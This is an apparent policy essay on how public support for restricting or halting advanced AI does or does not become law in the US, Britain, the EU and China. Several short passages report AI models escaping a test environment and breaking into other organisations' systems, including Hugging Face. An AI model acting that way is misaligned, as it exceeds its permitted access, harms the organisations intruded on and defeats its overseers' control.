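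The ballot measures are a much clearer test of whether public support changes policy, because they put a single question to voters without a party label, and no committee chair or president could block the result. Voters decided against data centres in 40 of the 41 measures. However, neighbours have strong practical reasons to care about a data centre, while few people expect to see superintelligence where they live. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centres a "convenient proxy" for wider arguments about the future, and anger at technology billionaires is part of this. Some of these votes were probably about AI in general, but nobody has measured how many.

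### Where support stops in the United States

The parties and the president have mostly kept American public support for restricting AI from becoming law. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that the outgoing Republican Congress largely promoted AI development and declined to restrict it. Trump has promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats send him bills. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber (290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes), so many Republicans would have to vote with the Democrats.

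Even without Trump, a ban would probably face a second obstacle, because the plans that Democrats described to Claims Journal after the election do not include a ban or a pause. They include independent testing of advanced AI, clearer liability for harm and protection from higher electricity costs. Voters make a similar choice when pollsters let them pick between guardrails and a ban, so Democratic leaders seem to be following opinion fairly well on this point.

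Low salience is a weaker explanation than it was a year or two ago. Data centres are now a salient issue, and in a Reuters poll from October, most voters said that Congress and the administration were not taking AI's risks seriously enough. But no one has yet shown that many people would change their vote over superintelligence in particular. Until then, a Republican who opposes a ban can disagree with his own voters at little political risk.

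Some states have passed AI laws, although Congress has not acted. California has a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, and ABC News reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in September to speed up its implementation. New York has the RAISE Act, a safety law that Bores helped to write. Neither law halts development, but they suggest that support for regulation can lead to legislation where the governing party agrees with it. Leading the Future wants a single set of national rules that would override such state laws.

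### Britain

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can get legislation passed much more easily than an American president can. Ministers decide which bills get debating time, their own MPs usually vote for those bills, and the House of Lords can delay most of them but not block them indefinitely. Ministers can also keep a subject off the timetable. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has twice introduced a bill to create an AI regulator. The first version passed the Lords in May 2024 but lapsed when Parliament dissolved later that month for the general election, and the second has not become law.

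The Labour Party won that election after promising "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In February 2025, 16 lawmakers from both main parties signed a statement asking ministers to keep the promise and warning that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security. ControlAI organised the statement, and Perrigo reported it alongside a ControlAI poll in which 60% of the public supported banning smarter-than-human AI. Binding regulation need not prohibit anything, so the lawmakers asked for less than the poll suggested the public would support.

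Ministers postponed the promised bill that same month, partly because they feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies, according to the Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI as ministers seek to align with Trump administration* (2025). ControlAI continued to collect signatures, and by December 2025 more than 100 MPs and peers, under a tenth of the two houses combined, had called for binding rules.

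In September 2026 a UK parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Ministers do not have to accept such recommendations, and at that point they had not decided what they wanted. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government that presented itself as a global leader but was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

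On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who chair other committees, that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). He quoted a letter received the day before from the government's AI Security Institute. The institute had evidence that companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models, but thought it "highly uncertain" how far this would go (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

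Burnham proposed that all countries accept the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out a plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wanted these principles in place before a British bill.

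Read strictly, the principle could rule out superintelligence, at least until someone knew how to control it. But Burnham did not propose a pause or a ban, and each country would presumably decide for itself what counts as control. Byrne, an MP who questioned him that day, wrote that many of the principles had appeared in a report on AI safety that his own committee published two weeks earlier. Parliament seems to have influenced the prime minister's statement, but no bill has followed.

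A serious argument for putting international agreement first is that a law applying only in Britain would restrain few of the companies that might build superintelligence. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China. A British law could restrict what these companies sell or do in Britain, but they might respond by doing less there. Britain is hardly one of the two players in the model by Roussel and colleagues, though it may have more influence as the host of a negotiation. The argument is a weaker reason to delay rules on testing or reporting, which a country can usefully apply to products sold in its own market.

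In Britain, the cabinet has not acted on public support for regulation. The government promised in its manifesto to regulate the most powerful models, and no court, president or opposing chamber prevented it from doing so. The delay has probably done the government little political harm, because few voters treat the issue as a priority. The next general election need not take place until 2029, and the polls that find large majorities for regulation have not shown that people would choose a party because of it. Support for a ban may also be weaker than the 60% suggests, but that can't explain the lack of a regulation bill, since 85% of Britons preferred stronger laws to voluntary guidelines.

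### The European Union

In the European Union, only the European Commission can normally propose a law. The elected Parliament and the governments of the member states, meeting in the Council, can then amend, pass or reject it. Parliament can ask for a proposal, and so can a million citizens from at least seven countries, but the Commission may refuse if it gives its reasons. If a majority of Europeans wanted a ban on superintelligence, they would therefore have to persuade the Commission, which they do not directly elect, to propose one before Parliament and the Council could vote on it.

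Neither the European Commission nor the European Parliament is known to have proposed a halt to advanced AI, and no member government appears to have either. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does ban some uses of AI, including social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. It also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of human control. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market and can fine one that refuses. This is closer to a power to halt AI than anything in American or British national law, but it applies to one model at a time and does not stop a company from developing the model elsewhere.

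More lobbying in Brussels has sought a pause in the AI Act than a pause in AI development. Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson called for the law to be paused in June 2025. In July, more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to major parts of it. A Commission spokesman publicly ruled out any pause, but in November the Commission proposed one in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It would postpone the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

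Negotiators for Parliament and the governments agreed on those later dates in May 2026. They also added a ban on AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent. The changes loosen the Act overall but tighten it on this subject, which had caused widespread public anger. The rules for the most powerful models, which matter most for superintelligence, kept their original timetable.

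The delay fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics well. The timetable for high-risk rules is technical, few voters follow it, and the companies affected had the motive and the staff to lobby. English and colleagues found that most people in Spain, Germany and Romania preferred effective regulation even if it slowed AI down. Nobody seems to have polled Europeans on the delay itself, and some might have accepted the Commission's argument that companies needed technical standards before they could comply.

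The Commission's monopoly on proposing laws would be a real obstacle to a European ban, but there has been little demand for a ban that would test it. The clearest evidence from continental Europe comes from France, where 42% wanted to slow AI sharply or pause it. In an earlier French poll, only 8% wanted to prevent its development. Published polls show no European majority for halting superintelligence, mainly because pollsters have hardly asked about it.

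## How public opinion reaches AI policy in China

China holds no competitive national elections, so people who want to halt advanced AI can't vote for a party that promises to. Public opinion still influences some Chinese policy, because officials collect complaints and worry about protests. Its influence on rules for advanced AI is hard to find. Industry, a small group of experts and the national leadership seem to have more influence on those rules.

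### Channels for opinion without elections

Petition offices at several levels of government receive letters and visits from people with grievances. Many governments also run online complaint boards, and the People's Daily website hosts a national one, the Message Board for Leaders.

Ministries and the national legislature usually publish draft rules and laws for comment. The legislature reported receiving about a million comments from 425,000 people on its civil code, which it passed in 2020. Officials can ignore comments they dislike, so a large number of comments doesn't prove that the public had much influence.

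Party and government offices also monitor online discussion and summarise it for their superiors. According to research by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, censors mainly target discussion of protests and other collective action, and often allow criticism of the government because it contains useful information.

The public probably influences policy most through the government's fear of unrest. In late November 2022, people in several cities protested against China's strict COVID-19 controls, and the government dropped most of them less than two weeks later. The controls were also hurting the economy and failing to contain the virus, so the protests may only have brought the change forward.

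### What makes county officials reply

In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) tested what makes local officials respond to the public. They posted a request for help on the government web forums of 2,103 counties, about 73% of China's counties.

The supposed sender and his wife had both lost their jobs and had a sick mother and a school-age son to support. A neighbourhood committee had told him he was not eligible for *dibao*, a cash benefit for poor households, and he asked the county's leaders to help him get it. The researchers sent this basic message to some counties and added one or two sentences for the others, assigning the versions at random. They checked for replies after 10 and 20 working days.

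| Addition to the message | Counties | Effect on reply rate (points) | Plausible range (points) | Effect on publicly visible replies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 519 | Baseline: 32% replied | – | Baseline: 21% |
| Others have the same problem and may act together | 525 | +10 | +4 to +16 | +11 |
| He will report the problem to higher officials | 531 | +8 | +2 to +14 | +5 |
| He is a loyal, long-standing party member | 528 | +4 | −2 to +10 | +4 |

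The plausible ranges come from the published standard errors, at the 95% level of confidence.

The hint of collective action raised the reply rate by nearly a third, though the man wrote only that "we'll try to figure out what we can do together". Most people who commented on the design beforehand had expected such a mild hint to have no measurable effect. The threat to tell higher officials worked about as well, and the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. Professing party loyalty had no clear effect, though the experiment can't rule out a moderate one.

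Only the hint of collective action clearly increased the number of publicly visible replies. Chen and colleagues suggest that a public reply efficiently calms a group of people with the same problem, while an official who fears a reprimand would rather settle the matter privately.

The experiment measured whether counties replied to a man asking for a benefit that already existed, and replying is much easier than changing a policy. Any reply written by a person counted as a response, even a request for more details. No county could order a national pause on AI, and the results are at least ten years old.

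Chinese counties typically send their top officials regular summaries of online complaints. Officials have most reason to act on a problem that could bring people together or make the officials look bad to their superiors. Workers who lose their jobs to AI in the same city might protest together, so their complaints would probably get more attention than most complaints about AI. People who worry about superintelligence have no comparable local grievance, so this system would probably transmit their views poorly even if there were many of them.

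### The generative AI rules of 2023

China's rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) are a useful test because the government published both a draft and a final version. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released the draft on 11 April 2023 and accepted comments by email and post until 10 May. The regulator and six other government bodies published the final text on 13 July, and the rules took effect on 15 August.

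| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Systems not offered to the public | No explicit exemption | Exempt |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
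| Prohibited output | Providers must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers must act promptly and retrain the model, with no three-month deadline |
| Security assessment | Before any public service starts | For services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Excessive use | Measures to protect all users | Measures to protect minors |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases or refusal to correct a problem | No separate fines, with penalties left mainly to existing laws |

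Companies had strong reasons to want most of these changes. No developer of a large language model could guarantee that all its training data was true, and retraining a model within three months would have been expensive. The exemption also let companies and universities develop models without following the rules, as long as they did not offer them to the public in China.

Ordinary users had less obvious reason to ask for the changes, since few people worried about AI would want lower penalties or less protection against excessive use. In the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's online survey that April, nine in ten respondents wanted a mandatory ethics and safety framework, but the regulator then made its draft less strict. The July text did help users in one way, by requiring providers to publish their procedure and time limits for handling complaints.

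The regulator did not publish the comments, so nobody outside the government can tell how many came from companies, academics or the wider public. Industry is the more likely source of the changes, but it probably had allies inside the state. On 28 April, during the comment period, the party's Politburo called for attention to both the development and the risks of artificial general intelligence. The ministries for industry and for science, which both have reasons to promote AI, were among the bodies that issued the final text with the regulator. Premier Li Qiang met internet executives the day before the rules appeared, at a time when China's economy was recovering slowly from the pandemic.

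Public opinion mattered as something the government wanted to control. Both versions prohibited content that incited people to overthrow the state, and the July text required security assessments only for services that could sway opinion or mobilise people. This fits the county experiment, in which officials were sensitive to even a slight risk of collective action. Neither version limited how capable a model could be.

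### Official positions in 2026

On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, announced that China would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. China still had no national law specifically on AI, according to Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026). The agency also wants safety standards and ethical rules for AI systems at every stage from development to use.

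The planned AI law would require companies to manage risks and disclose safety incidents, but it would also give them transition periods and regulatory "sandboxes" for trying out products under supervision. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) links the timing to incidents abroad in which models made by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. That is the outlet's interpretation, and plans for the law predate those incidents. China's cabinet put an AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023, and in early 2026 the justice minister promised faster work on AI legislation.

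According to the business news outlet Yicai (2026), Wang did refer to the public when discussing everyday harms. He described job losses as a risk that concerns the people, and algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and leaks of private data as problems that concern society. He promised to monitor the effects on jobs and strengthen the social safety net. Chinese officials often describe policies as a response to the people's concerns, so this wording is only weak evidence that complaints caused the policy. But it is consistent with the available surveys, in which fraud and privacy were prominent worries. Yicai's report mentions no public concern about losing control of AI.

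The strongest official language on that danger appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal. *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), published under the name Qing Yuan, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might threaten human survival. The journal's website included the passage in an extract 11 days later.

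This warning is one sentence in a long essay mostly about international cooperation and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing Yuan wants AI to remain under human control but industry to have room to experiment, and suggests that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief. The essay does not call for slowing development. In jacquesthibs (2026), *Trump on superintelligence*, the China specialist Matt Sheehan calls the passage the strongest statement on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, but jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

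Qing Yuan's essay cites no Chinese survey, petition or public demand. It mentions public opinion mainly as something criminals can stir up with fake videos and recordings. It does say that demand from developing countries prompted China to set up a new international AI organisation. For guidance, the essay relies on a speech President Xi Jinping gave in Shanghai on 17 July, in which he told his audience to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation quoted by MIRI.

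Zhong Yan's *Who Takes the Blame for AI That May Go Out of Control?* (2026), a commentary published on the journal's website a week after the speech, also relied on expert and leadership views. Zhong discussed OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He cited warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk and doubts from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The only members of the public quoted were American internet users, who compared the incident to the film *The Terminator*. Zhong ruled out refusing to develop AI. TMTPost (2026) reported that a week later, on 31 July, the planning agency promised to speed up the AI law.

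*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces Chinese interest in catastrophic AI risk to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Academics are among the main channels for policy ideas in China, and members of this group had good connections in government. International meetings then made their concerns more respectable. Singer and colleagues also think that the government backed the resulting safety institute largely because it wanted a place in global discussions, and that economic growth remained the government's priority.

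Chinese leaders do not all emphasise the same risks. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published an essay on six dangers of AI, including a threat to the political regime. Chen treats public opinion mainly as a source of danger. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) points out that he gave most prominence to deepfakes and influence campaigns that could damage social stability, and did not mention human extinction.

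The planned AI law may provide better evidence of what the public can change. The legislature normally publishes draft laws for comment, so researchers could compare successive drafts, as they can with the 2023 rules. If worker protections became stronger between drafts despite company objections, public pressure would be a plausible reason.

### Would a halt need public demand?

One argument is that China is unlikely to halt advanced AI because few of its people are asking for it. A halt could slow economic growth, and leaders face no visible public pressure to accept that. In the county experiment, officials were more likely to reply when ignoring a message carried some risk, and ignoring people who would like a pause currently carries very little.

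Nobody knows how low support for a halt is in China. The two surveys that asked about a pause used unrepresentative samples, and some respondents may have hidden their support. Xi Jinping has warned about loss of control of AI despite low public demand. In the United States, by contrast, polls have found majorities for a pause or ban, but Congress has passed neither. Public demand is therefore a poor guide to whether either country will act.

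The opposing argument is that China's leaders could order a halt without public demand and win people over afterwards. In September 2021, for example, the central bank and nine other state bodies declared all cryptocurrency business illegal, although there had been no prominent public campaign for a ban. But cryptocurrency mattered far less to China's economic plans than AI does, so the ban shows that leaders can act without public demand, but not that they would be willing to give up superintelligence.

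The abolition of the presidential term limit in 2018 is a stronger example because leaders seem to have acted against public opinion. Nicholson and Huang's list experiment suggests that most people privately opposed the change, although a majority endorsed it when asked directly. Leaders can apparently get majority support in polls without persuading most people. If China announced a halt to superintelligence development, a later survey showing high support would be weak evidence that people had wanted the halt.

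Officials would have some difficulty explaining a sudden halt, since Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering". Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Beijing sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. But official media have changed course quickly before, as in December 2022, when they switched within a few weeks from stressing the dangers of COVID-19 to stressing how mild the new variant was. Official media could also draw on warnings they have already published, including the one in *Qiushi*. An agreement that bound the United States equally would be easier to present as a Chinese success.

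Public opinion would probably matter more once a halt had begun, and its effect would depend on what the halt covered. Most people would notice little if the government stopped only the development of superintelligence. A broader pause that closed companies or cost many jobs could cause the kind of shared grievance that worries officials. Widespread job losses caused by AI could instead create pressure to restrict it, although affected workers would be more likely to demand compensation or limits on automation than a ban on superintelligence.

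The argument that leaders could act without public demand is the more convincing of the two, but it does not show that they are likely to. Whether they do depends mainly on how they weigh the danger of losing control of AI against the danger of falling behind the United States. In September 2026 the government rejected calls for a slowdown, and its statements since then have not reversed that position.
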